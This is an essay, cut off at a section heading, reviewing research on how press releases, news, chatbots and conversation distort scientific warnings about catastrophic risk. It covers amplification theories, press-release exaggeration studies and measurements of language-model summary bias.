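# How media and social platforms change scientific warnings about catastrophic risk, and what this does to public alarm

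## The path of a scientific warning, and theories of how alarm grows or fades

Scientists sometimes warn that a process already under way could do enormous harm decades later. They have given such warnings about climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Very few people read the original warnings. Most hear of them through a news story, a campaign, a post or a friend, and each retelling changes the wording, the emphasis or both. Psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers study these changes and their effect on public concern.

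A long-horizon risk is a possible harm, years or decades ahead, that people cannot check against their own experience. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm to a large part of humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. These categories overlap, but not every catastrophic risk is a long-horizon one, since a nuclear war could happen next week. The slow loss of one stretch of coast by 2080 is a long-horizon risk but is too small to be catastrophic in this sense.

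### Why these warnings arrive second-hand

People learn about most everyday dangers from experience. It can reassure them, as driving does, or alarm them, as floods do, and either way it gives them some idea of how bad a hazard is and how far they can manage it. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) made this point in *The Social Amplification of Risk* and added that people without such experience learn about a risk from other people and from the media. Nobody has experienced a risk that is still decades away, so even researchers work from models, historical analogies and judgement.

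Even people who live beside a hazard depend on others to tell them about it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a woman who wept in front of television cameras about Love Canal, her neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, which stood on buried chemical waste. She had never analysed a water sample, and her fear came from acquaintances and news reports. Kuran and Sunstein stress that people can hold beliefs acquired this way very deeply.

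A scientific warning passes through a series of people and organisations, each of which changes it. A typical route starts with a scientific paper. A university press office turns the paper into a release for journalists, and researchers who compared releases with papers have measured exaggeration even at this early step. A newsroom selects the story and gives it a headline. A campaign group picks out the part that supports its demand. Users of a social platform repost it, and the platform's software determines who sees it. Finally, people mention it in conversation. Warnings also skip steps or return to earlier ones, for instance when a widely shared post becomes a news story.

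Suppose researchers find that harvests could fail on three continents in the same year, with "a 10% chance, between 2040 and 2090, if emissions stay high, in one model". Each part of that phrase is a qualifier, meaning a part of a warning that limits it by giving its probability, range of dates, conditions or type of evidence. Suppose also that each station on the warning's path removes one qualifier.

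| Station | Version after the cut | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | A 10% chance of harvest failure on three continents, between 2040 and 2090, if emissions stay high, in one model | Nothing |
| Press office | A 10% chance of harvest failure on three continents, between 2040 and 2090, if emissions stay high | The type of evidence |
| Newsroom | A 10% chance of harvest failure on three continents between 2040 and 2090 | The condition |
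| Campaign group | Harvests could fail on three continents between 2040 and 2090 | The figure |
| Platform | Harvests could fail on three continents | The dates |
| Conversation | Harvests are going to fail on three continents | "Could", the last trace of probability |

Most of these cuts are easy to defend individually, since few readers know why it matters that a result comes from a single model, and a headline has little room for a condition. The final version is still an exaggeration because it makes a stronger claim than its source. Exaggeration in this sense doesn't depend on the actual risk; the model may have underestimated it, and the true chance may be 40%. Cuts can also make a warning seem less serious. If a newsroom kept "in one model" but dropped the mention of harvests, readers would see only a technical curiosity.

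Small losses at each retelling add up quickly. If each of the five retellings keeps a given qualifier with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the qualifier survives in 0.8⁵, or about a third, of final versions. If the four original qualifiers are also kept or lost independently of one another, about one final version in a hundred keeps all four and about one in five keeps none. For a given qualifier to survive in nine out of ten final versions, each retelling would have to keep it about 98% of the time.

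Assuming independence is a simplification. A reporter who calls the researcher can restore what the press office cut, and a hurried editor may drop three qualifiers together. People also don't drop words at random. In one experiment that Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite, people who passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain made the risk sound greater as they went. The arithmetic also leaves out how listeners respond, which may be to panic, dismiss the warning or forget it. Three theories, from 1972, 1988 and 1999, are attempts to explain these responses, and the 1988 theory is the broadest.

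### The social amplification of risk

Engineers and regulators usually define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the size of its consequences. That definition makes a certain loss of 1,000 lives and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million equal risks. Most people treat them differently. They also care whether they chose the exposure, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could end in catastrophe. Kasperson and colleagues, a group of geographers, psychologists and others at Clark University and the institute Decision Research, wanted to explain the resulting puzzle of why hazards that technical experts rate as minor sometimes set off massive public reactions, with large social and economic costs.

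Their framework starts with signals, a term they took from communications theory. A signal is any piece of information about a risk, whether from personal experience or a report. Amplification here means a rise in the attention or concern a risk receives as information about it travels, and attenuation means a fall.

The signals then pass through stations, of which Kasperson and colleagues list seven: the scientist who assesses the risk, the institution that manages it, the news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders, personal networks and public agencies. A station strengthens some signals, weakens or deletes others, adds its own and sends on a new message. That message has several layers. In the harvest example, the 10% figure is factual, "our food supply is in danger" is an inference, "the government has failed us" is a value judgement and a photograph of cracked soil is a symbol.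 Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols was the most powerful single way to change a message's effect.

The list includes the scientist, because filtering can begin in the risk assessment itself. The example given is ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain that the US Environmental Protection Agency examined in 1984. The public was anxious about food and groundwater at the time, so the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source. As a result, journalists and politicians heard from the start about contaminated food and water but nothing about the air.

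Whether alarm grows or fades depends partly on the volume of information, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what associations its words carry. A large volume can raise concern whether or not the content is accurate, and Kasperson and colleagues doubted that reassuring statements could cancel out frightening ones, even in balanced coverage. When experts argue in public about a hazard that people already fear, they are likely to increase that fear, because the dispute gives the impression that nobody understands the danger. Even fair reporting of scientific disagreement may therefore alarm readers.

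In the next stage, people respond to the risk. They simplify it using rules of thumb and their own values, and political groups fold it into existing quarrels. A place or technology may acquire a stigma, so people avoid it. People also judge an event by what it suggests about future danger, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little lasting disturbance, because people understand trains, while a small accident in a nuclear reactor leads people to expect worse. Their examples of high-signal events include a report that industrial chemicals were depleting the ozone layer, from which the public learned that a new and possibly catastrophic risk had appeared. Long-horizon risks have no accident to point to, so a published finding has to serve as the event.

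Responses then produce secondary effects that spread outwards. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation, by the framework's account, but it devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter regulation of the entire industry and wider opposition to it. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, rival French producers celebrated at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than a quarter. Secondary effects can even increase the original danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, and shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

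The same processes can also reduce alarm. Kasperson and colleagues called this attenuation, and their examples were well-documented hazards that drew little public interest: indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and carcinogenic moulds in peanut butter. They did not regard attenuation as simply a failure, because people face far too many risks to attend to each and must ignore most of them to cope with daily life.

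The framework has no rule for predicting whether alarm about a given warning will grow or fade. Its creators called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict anything. More than thirty years later, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, described it as an umbrella for other theories of risk. The two other theories are narrower and make more definite claims.

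### How alarm feeds on itself

The economist Kuran and the legal scholar Sunstein built their account on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In an availability cascade, repetition makes a risk seem more plausible, which causes more repetition.

Two motives drive it, concern for reputation and the need for information. In their example, A and B say that the Love Canal site is dangerous. C doubts it, but agrees aloud to avoid being called stupid or callous. D then arrives, finds three alarmed neighbours and reasons that they cannot all be wrong. The two motives reinforce each other, since D would have felt safe if C had not hidden those doubts to protect a reputation. D's reasoning is not foolish, because when people know little about a hazard, other people's opinions are some evidence. Each new convert then adds to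 the apparent evidence for the next.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs" and find them in government, business, the media and charities. Their campaigns often do good by forcing attention on problems that a society has long ignored. But success depends heavily on timing, vivid examples and reaching the right groups early, and the side with fewer resources can win. One warning may therefore succeed and another fail even when the evidence for both is equally good, which the older framework does not imply.

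A cascade can also suppress concern. In a footnote, Kuran and Sunstein add to their example a prominent newspaper columnist who dismisses the danger, and another person who is privately frightened but feigns calm because the columnist could damage her career. If enough people are in her position, most of society may dismiss a grave risk. A scientist who feared a catastrophe but kept quiet to avoid seeming hysterical would contribute in the same way.

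Kuran and Sunstein's evidence is weaker than the mechanism they propose. They present their three main cases, Love Canal, the apple-growing chemical Alar and the crash of TWA Flight 800, as costly errors. Because all three are overreactions, they cannot show how often cascades mislead people and how often they spread something true. In their best comparison, Kuran and Sunstein argue that Americans fear industrial waste dumps far more than deer because the media seldom mention deer, although collisions with deer killed 100 people in the United States in 1996. That argument depends on a count of deaths, which does not exist for a risk that lies decades ahead.

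### How alarm fades

Neither theory explains why concern fades while the problem remains. Anthony Downs had offered an explanation a generation earlier in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), when American interest in the environment was surging. He thought most public problems in the United States go through an issue-attention cycle, in which public interest rises and falls largely regardless of how serious the problem is.

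In the first stage, only experts and interest groups are worried, though conditions are often worse than they will be when the public takes notice. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, but people are confident that society can fix the problem soon. In the third stage, they learn that a real solution would be expensive and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them, such as the car traffic that causes smog. Interest declines in the fourth stage as some people become discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the subject, and others get bored. By then a newer problem is usually competing for their attention. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals of interest, though the agencies and programmes created during the period of alarm tend to survive.

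According to Downs, three traits make a problem prone to the cycle: most people do not suffer much from it, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting or no longer is. A long-horizon risk has the first trait in an extreme form, since hardly anyone suffers from it yet. Climate change also has the second. Whether it stays exciting depends on whether new events keep occurring.

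Downs worked from observation and collected no data on attention. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the pattern in the structure of the US federal government. They counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks fell at different times. In areas whose peak fell in the middle of the period, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

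The second finding is more informative than the first, because almost any uneven series has a highest decade. It supports Downs's remark that problems that once drew wide attention keep more of it afterward than problems that never did. However, the study measures agencies, and agencies outlast the concern that produced them. It also provides little evidence about the environment, the subject that inspired Downs. All recorded activity on the environment took place in the 1960s and 1970s, two thirds of it in the 1970s, so the data end before any decline could appear.

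If coverage of the harvest study tripled within a week and almost stopped two months later, someone using the 1988 framework would look for the stations that amplified and then weakened the warning, and would follow the ripples into food prices or farm policy. But the framework could have explained the study going unnoticed just as easily. Kuran and Sunstein would expect anonymous surveys to find people less certain than they sounded in public, and would expect one respected doubter to weaken the consensus considerably. Downs would expect interest to drop once people saw what cutting emissions would cost them, even if the evidence hadn't changed, and would expect any new office for food security to still exist ten years later. Researchers could check Kuran and Sunstein's predictions, and Downs's, against data.

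### The missing baseline

Saying that the media amplified a risk seems to imply that some other level of concern would have been right. Critics have raised this objection from the beginning. In the James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic*, a critic of the framework asks whether "amplified" means that the coverage is out of proportion to the risk or that the risk itself grows.

Kasperson and colleagues had anticipated this criticism in 1988. They wrote that there is no "true" risk separate from a socially "distorted" one, since public response helps determine how large a risk is. On this view, amplification can correct a technical assessment that counts only deaths and injuries, because public alarm also reflects lost trust, unfairness and the burden on future generations.

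The reply is good, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which in practice treats expert opinion as the baseline. The framework was meant to explain why risks that are minor "as assessed by technical experts" cause so much concern, and the paper's examples of attenuation are all hazards that experts take more seriously than the public does.

Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, extend this point to trust. Following Rayner and Rip, who both criticised the framework in 1988, they find two hidden assumptions in it: that someone knows the right level of concern, and that they deserve the public's trust. These assumptions lead easily to what Bearth and Siegrist call the "trust deficit model", in which officials and researchers see distrust as a defect of the public and fear that it will make people worry about the wrong things. They think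 this fear is itself harmful, because it puts communicators on the defensive. They also find little evidence for the general collapse of trust on which the fear is based. In a 2017 European survey, trust in the national government had held steady or risen in most countries. In a US study, trust in political institutions declined continuously, but trust in scientists did not.

Their main case is the 2011 meltdown at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. US newspapers treated it as an isolated natural disaster, while German papers wrote about energy alternatives and policy, and Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power. Judging which country reacted correctly requires a prior view on nuclear energy, which is the critics' point. Bearth and Siegrist acknowledge that it is also hard to tell whether German coverage changed German opinion or followed it.

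They go further and hold that the framework cannot be tested empirically, because of its metaphors and its many interdependent parts. This seems right for the framework as a whole, since it counts a rise in concern as amplification and a fall as attenuation, so any outcome would fit. But parts of it can be tested. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, an early study of 128 hazard events, compared physical consequences, media coverage and public perceptions, and concluded that social processes substantially shape the eventual impact, in ways that vary systematically with the type of risk.

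The baseline problem is worst for long-horizon risks, because there are no casualty figures and experts may disagree widely. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by using the terms only to make comparisons. They can measure whether attention to a warning rose or fell between two stations, and whether a retelling is stronger than its source, without deciding how worried people should be.

### Twenty years of US risk news

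*Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025) tested the media part of the framework on a large scale. Earlier researchers had mostly picked one scare and counted the stories about it, which makes any scare look important. Bryce and colleagues instead collected risk news of every kind published by 17 US outlets between January 2000 and July 2021. An article qualified if it contained the word "risk" and at least one related term, such as "hazard", "threat" or "uncertainty". Removing duplicates and irrelevant material left 271,854 articles. Software grouped these into 32 topics by the words that occurred together, and the researchers sorted the topics into seven categories, including health, geopolitics, technology and the environment.

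To find "signal events", they removed seasonal patterns and long-term trends from each category's daily article count, then used a statistical test to identify days with abnormally heavy coverage, 237 in all. To count as an event, a story needed at least two such days within a month, with at least 15 articles on each.

Only 14 events reached the threshold. They include the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the Iraq war, Hurricane Katrina, the financial crisis, Fukushima and several phases of the COVID-19 pandemic. Swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 did not reach it. The 14 events together account for about 3% of the articles, so most risk news is routine. Coverage of these events lasted 40 days on average, with a range from two days to 169.

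Two episodes differed from the rest. Coverage of the "War on Terror" began with air safety after the attacks of September 2001 and moved into geopolitics. COVID-19 coverage spread from the health pages into business, schools, sport and entertainment, and total risk news rose by 72%. The pandemic also drew attention away from other health risks, including the opioid crisis and women's health. Bryce and colleagues call this crowding out, and believe they are the first to demonstrate it empirically. It is a form of attenuation that happens without anyone playing a risk down. A study of a single scare would have missed this effect, which fits Downs's idea that problems compete for limited attention.

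The environment made up just 6% of risk news. Its three signal events were Katrina, Fukushima and the 2017 hurricane season, all sudden disasters with striking pictures. Climate change itself produced no signal event. Bryce and colleagues suggest that it generates too little headline news from day to day. They may be right, but their method would probably have missed it anyway, because removing long-term trends also removed the pattern that a slowly growing risk would leave. Their search terms would also have missed any story about human extinction that never used the word "risk".

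The study tests only part of the framework. It confirms that newsrooms amplify some hazards and play down others, and that coverage of one event can spread to other subjects. Bryce and colleagues left out social media and local news, and they did not measure what the public thought, so the half of the framework that concerns public response remains untested here. Counting articles also cannot show whether any of them stated a risk more strongly than the scientists had, which would require comparing the articles with the scientific papers.

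## Comparisons of research papers, press releases and news stories

To find where a claim was exaggerated, researchers collect the scientific paper, its press release and the news stories that followed. They find the same claim in each and grade its strength on a fixed scale. The exaggeration began in the first document whose grade is higher than the paper's. Studying the news stories alone cannot show where the exaggeration began. *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention* (Haneef, Lazarus and colleagues, 2015) found something misleading in 88% of 130 health stories from Google News, but did not determine whether journalists had added it or copied it from the papers.

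The best-known scale for rating the strength of a claim comes from *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014). Suppose a study finds that people who drink more wine get more cancer. The most cautious wording is that wine "is associated with" cancer, followed by "is linked to", "might increase the risk of", "can increase the risk of" and, strongest of all, "increases the risk of". If the paper uses "is associated with" and the press release uses "can increase", the claim became three steps stronger in the release, and a newspaper that printed "can increase" repeated the exaggeration without adding to it.

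These comparisons use the paper as the baseline, but the paper may itself be wrong. Sumner and colleagues counted only exaggeration added after the paper, though they expected many papers to overstate their own findings.

### University press releases and the news

Sumner and colleagues gathered 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They spent three to four hours coding each paper with its release and stories, looking for three kinds of exaggeration. The first was advice to readers that was more direct than any in the paper. The second was a stronger claim of cause and effect than the paper made, when the study had only observed a correlation. A correlation between drinking wine and a cancer, for example, may arise because wine drinkers differ from other people in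 some other way that causes the cancer. The third was a conclusion about humans that the paper had not drawn from its experiments on animals or cells.

| Kind of exaggeration | Releases containing it | News containing it, after an exaggerated release | News containing it, after other releases | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% of 213 | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause and effect from a correlation | 33% of 182 | 81% | 18% | 20 |
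| Humans from animals or cells | 36% of 105 | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. After a release with an exaggerated causal claim, 81% of news stories contained a similar exaggeration and 19% did not, which gives odds of about 4.3. After other releases, the odds were 18 to 82, or about 0.2. The odds ratio is 4.3 divided by 0.2, or roughly 20, although exaggerated news was four and a half times as likely (81% compared with 18%). For claims about humans, the odds ratio of 56 corresponds to a ninefold difference in percentages. That ratio is very imprecise. Only 19 exaggerated releases of this kind led to any news, and the 95% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, runs from 15 to 211.

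Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, since some stories were exaggerated even when the press release was not. But the percentages and story counts imply that about 70% to 85% of exaggerated stories, depending on the kind of exaggeration, followed an exaggerated release.

Scientists share the blame for this with press officers. They usually help draft press releases and approve them before they go out, and in a preliminary survey by Sumner and colleagues, a surprising number described their own releases as exaggerated. This supports Kasperson and colleagues' decision to include scientists in their list of stations.

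The study is itself correlational, and some papers may be so easy to exaggerate in a particular way that a press officer and a journalist do so independently. Sumner and colleagues doubted that this explains much, because other evidence, including the quotations and study details in their own sample, suggests that press releases are the main source of science news.

Sumner and colleagues found little sign that exaggerated press releases won more news coverage. If they did, universities would have a strong reason to keep exaggerating. At least one news story followed 59% of the releases with exaggerated advice and 52% of those without. The figures were 57% and 50% for causal claims, and 50% and 43% for claims about humans. None of these differences was statistically significant, but all were in the same direction, and the data leave room for an advantage of more than 20 percentage points.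 Exaggeration may therefore have a modest benefit that the study was too small to detect. Caution did not seem to reduce coverage either. Of the releases with a caveat about cause and effect, 69% led to news, compared with 51% of those without, although very few releases had one.

### Spin in the paper and numbers missing from the release

Sumner and colleagues accepted whatever the paper claimed, so their method misses any problems introduced in writing it. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) looked for such problems in reports of 70 randomised controlled trials, which assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. They searched for "spin", by which they meant reporting that plays up the benefit of the treatment. The most common form was failing to mention that the treatment had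 made no significant difference to the trial's main outcome.

Yavchitz and colleagues found spin in the conclusions of 40% of the abstracts and in 47% of the press releases. Spin appeared in 26 of the 28 releases whose abstracts had it, but in only 7 of the 42 whose abstracts did not. They also found a news story for 41 of the trials. The abstract had spin in 17 of those trials, and in 16 of the 17 the same spin appeared in both the press release and the news story.

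The press releases also gave a more favorable impression of the treatments than the full papers did. Assessors who read the full papers judged the treatment beneficial in 54% of the trials, while others who saw only the press releases judged it beneficial in 79%.

Much of the distortion in newspaper stories may therefore begin in the research paper, before the press release is written. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) support this with a different measure in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*. They estimated that 40% of 168 papers with purely correlational evidence contained causal claims. In the harvest example, the researchers could easily have dropped "in one model" from the abstract before any press officer saw it.

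A press release can also mislead by omission. Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (reported in Medical Xpress, 2012) recorded whether news stories gave basic facts such as a treatment's harms, the research's limitations and the absolute risk, which is the actual share of people affected. Without the absolute risk, "doubles the risk" could mean a rise from one in a million to two in a million. They started from 100 articles in five medical journals and randomly sampled 343 of the 759 resulting newspaper stories (NEJM Clinician). Absolute risks appeared in 53% of stories when the journal's press release gave them and in 9% when it did not. The researchers concluded that releases generally influenced the stories more than the journal abstracts did, as quoted in a summary by the Association of Health Care Journalists.

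Medical journals may exaggerate somewhat less than universities in their press releases. Buhse, Rahn and colleagues (2018) report in *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* that, of the journal press releases Sumner's group examined, 23% contained exaggerated advice and 21% contained exaggerated causal claims. Exaggeration in these releases was also linked to exaggeration in the news.

### Attempts to make press releases more accurate

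Many press officers welcomed the 2014 study. Bratton and colleagues, from the same Cardiff University group, then checked whether press releases had changed. They compared releases from the first half of 2014 with releases from the first half of 2015, just after publication, using the original 20 universities and the BMJ, the medical journal that had published the study. Software removed every mention of the year so that the coders could not tell which period a release came from. Among releases about papers that made no causal claim, the share with a causal overstatement fell from 28% to 13%.

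This evidence is thin. Only 98 releases qualified. The rate in the 2011 releases, graded on a similar scale, was 19%, so the 2014 rate may have been unusually high. Bratton and colleagues acknowledge that staff turnover and other criticism of health news could also have contributed to the drop. Overstatement in the news fell from 30% to 20%, but the change was not statistically significant. Even a real improvement in releases would have only a small effect on the news, because journalists drop some exaggerations and add others. Bratton and colleagues calculated that halving the rate in releases should have lowered the rate in news only from about 30% to 22%.

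Sumner and colleagues counted a change from "linked to" to "might increase" as a strengthening, but later experiments showed that readers do not consistently treat those phrases as different in strength. On the newer scale, only "can cause" and outright causal claims count as overstatements of a correlation, which is largely why the 2011 rate is 19% on that scale and 33% on the old one. The finding on advice did not replicate in a later sample, probably because exaggerated advice is hard to define. Claims about humans in reports of animal research became rarer after British institutions committed to openness about animal experiments, because institutions had sometimes used vague wording to hide their animal laboratories. The link between causal claims in press releases and in news stories has been replicated in several studies, which makes it the most reliable of these results.

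Only an experiment can show whether changing a press release changes the news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran one with nine British press offices between September 2016 and May 2017. The offices sent in draft releases, which the researchers randomly assigned to four groups, and 312 releases entered the analysis. For one group, the researchers proposed headlines and main claims that matched the evidence, using words such as "may" for a correlation. For another, they proposed an explicit statement of what the study could prove, for example that an observational study could not show that wine caused cancer. A third group received both proposals, and the control group received an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The team then coded 2,257 news items without knowing which group each came from.

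The press offices were free to refuse suggestions, and accepted 60% of the changes to main claims, 41% of the changes to headlines and 59% of the proposed statements. A bigger problem for the trial was that many drafts were already cautious, perhaps because offices that volunteered for it had already begun to change. Among releases about observational studies, 91% of main claims were cautious in the groups that received wording suggestions and 82% in the groups that did not, so the trial had only a small difference whose effects it could measure.

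The results depend on the method of analysis. An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as the researchers randomised them, regardless of what the final releases contained. This guards against bias, but it showed only small effects. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time in the groups with adjusted claims and 52% in the others, a statistically significant difference. The differences for main claims (62% against 60%) and explicit statements (15% against 10%) were not significant.

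An as-treated analysis, which sorts the releases by what they contained when issued, shows much wider gaps. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time after a release with a matching headline and 32% of the time after other releases. An explicit statement about causation appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one and in under 1% when it did not. But this comparison is no longer randomised, so offices that accept careful wording may also handle different research or deal with different journalists.

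Even so, four stories in five dropped an explicit caveat that was in the press release, and journalists almost never added one that was missing. The harvest arithmetic used an assumed 80% chance that a qualifier survives each retelling. A whole sentence of caution seems far less likely to survive a single step from press office to newsroom.

Adams and colleagues found that 55% of releases led to news with or without the wording suggestions, so coverage did not fall. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the two sets of releases hardly differed. In the as-treated analysis, 66% of releases with explicit caveats led to news, compared with 52% of the others. But press offices may add caveats mainly when they already expect strong interest, a possibility that Sumner and colleagues had raised about their own data.

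### Chatbots as a new station

Scientists, reporters and students increasingly ask chatbots to summarise research, which adds another step between a paper and the public. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it referred to a whole category without any quantity, used the present tense ("reduces" for "reduced"), or recommended an action. One original text reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

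Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When models were simply asked to summarize the abstracts, broad conclusions appeared in 46 of DeepSeek's summaries, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models stayed closest to the originals and did not differ significantly from them, with 19 containing broad conclusions for Claude 2 and 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies usually increased the count. DeepSeek's rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24.

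Peters and Chin-Yee also compared chatbot summaries of 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the chatbot summaries. University press officers, who have more reason to promote the research, might have drawn broad conclusions more often than these experts did. The paper's abstract gives the result as "nearly five times more likely", which confuses odds with likelihood. Live Science exaggerated the result further in *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, which rounds the figure up to five and applies it to LLaMA and to all 4,900 summaries, although the comparison with experts excluded LLaMA and used only 600.

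Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether other evidence supported the broader claims, so those claims could still be true. For *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues showed 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees unqualified findings, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", and more cautious versions. Compared with psychologists and biomedical researchers, laypeople thought the unqualified findings applied more widely and were more credible. A scientist may therefore approve a sweeping sentence without realising how widely the public will apply it. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave even higher ratings than the laypeople. When asked for the best way to report a finding, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the unqualified form, while ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified form 52% of the time.

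*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models, and it measures certainty instead of breadth. The researchers had models rewrite 397 one-sentence findings as if for The New York Times, then used another model to judge which version sounded more certain. They checked this judge against the ratings of 129 people, who often disagreed with one another. GPT-5.4 altered the certainty of 46% of the findings, Claude Opus 4.7 of 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash of 70%. People who had written news texts about the same findings altered the certainty of 24%. The comparison is rough because the human writers had other aims and more context.

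Gemini 3.5 Flash made 50% of findings sound more certain and about 20% sound less certain. GPT-5.4 made 15% sound more certain and 31% sound less certain. The same scientific warning might therefore sound settled or doubtful depending on the chatbot.

No simple remedy has emerged. Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty, which lowered the average rate of change in news rewriting from 64% to 42%. Only the instruction to keep the original certainty balanced the increases and decreases. The two studies' results differ on temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of a model's wording. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at a temperature of zero, while Belem and colleagues found more distortion of certainty. Repeated paraphrasing can increase the distortion. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased its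 own versions of medical sentences, the share with inflated certainty rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. With general scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports better results from a test in which models answered set questions about papers on the role of microbes in cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers, while two smaller models made two and seven. A set question leaves a model less room to change the content than a request for a news item does, which may explain the better results. But the larger models omitted more than the smaller ones, and most qualifiers are lost through omission. In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) want AI literature tools to report how much they have removed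 and whether the reader can recover it.

Companies have released newer models since these tests. The rates also vary so much by model and task that no single figure describes AI summaries in general.

### From health findings to warnings of catastrophe

Nearly all of this evidence concerns health, and researchers have extended it to more countries more readily than to more subjects. For example, Winters, Larsson and colleagues (2019), in *The association between quality measures of medical university press releases*, studied 507 releases from medical universities in Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. One obstacle to covering more subjects is that coding by hand is slow. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes software that detects exaggeration by comparing abstracts with press releases, but it was also built for health research.

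Journalists probably also depend on press releases when they cover subjects other than medicine. Climate and AI reporters work to deadlines too, and nothing about medicine explains why a caveat missing from a press release would also be missing from the news story. Adams and colleagues expected their conclusions to apply wherever cautious wording is relevant, but noted that this still needed confirmation.

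These rates of exaggeration may not apply to warnings of catastrophe. The researchers mostly coded claims about causation, advice and animal experiments, whereas such a warning depends on a probability, a range of dates and a set of conditions. Schwartz and colleagues came closest by looking at absolute risks. But an absolute risk in medicine usually comes from counting patients, while the probability of a catastrophe decades away is a judgement or the output of a model. Exaggeration may also reassure people rather than alarm them. The spin that Yavchitz and colleagues found made treatments look better than they were, so frequent exaggeration in health news is not evidence that the news is too alarming.

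Many warnings of catastrophe also begin as an open letter, a speech or a long assessment report, so there is no single paper to compare the coverage with. Researchers then have to trace climate and AI claims back to their sources one at a time. Fields differ in how cautiously their papers state claims, and so in how much caution the coverage can remove. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) compared journals and found the weakest claims in the humanities and social sciences and the strongest in formal sciences such as mathematics. A forecast of famine or war draws on several fields at once, so its sources may not be equally cautious.

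*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding by Jackson and colleagues that language models are less likely to explain a probability when the scenario is more severe or the user sounds anxious. If that holds for global catastrophes, people who ask a chatbot about one will often get no explanation of how likely it is.

Health researchers can also check a claim against later studies. Bratton and colleagues cite work in which researchers pooled later studies and found that about half of the correlations behind causal claims in the media did not hold up. No such check is possible yet for a risk that lies decades ahead.

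## Experiments that pass a warning from person to person

Psychologists stage conversations to study what happens when a reader tells someone else about a news story. Real conversations of this kind are rarely recorded, so they can't be studied by comparing documents. In a transmission chain, the first participant reads some material and passes it on to a second, who has not seen it. The second tells a third, and so on, as in the children's game of telephone. Frederic Bartlett pioneered the method with a Native American story, which his British participants gradually reshaped to fit their own culture.

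A chain experiment isolates the effect of retelling a warning, because no editor chooses the story, no software ranks it and nobody earns more by making it exciting. If messages still change in the same direction across many chains, then memory, judgement and conversation must be enough to change them. Starting many chains from the same message also lets researchers distinguish a general tendency from the effect of one forgetful participant.

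### Ten people and a controversial chemical

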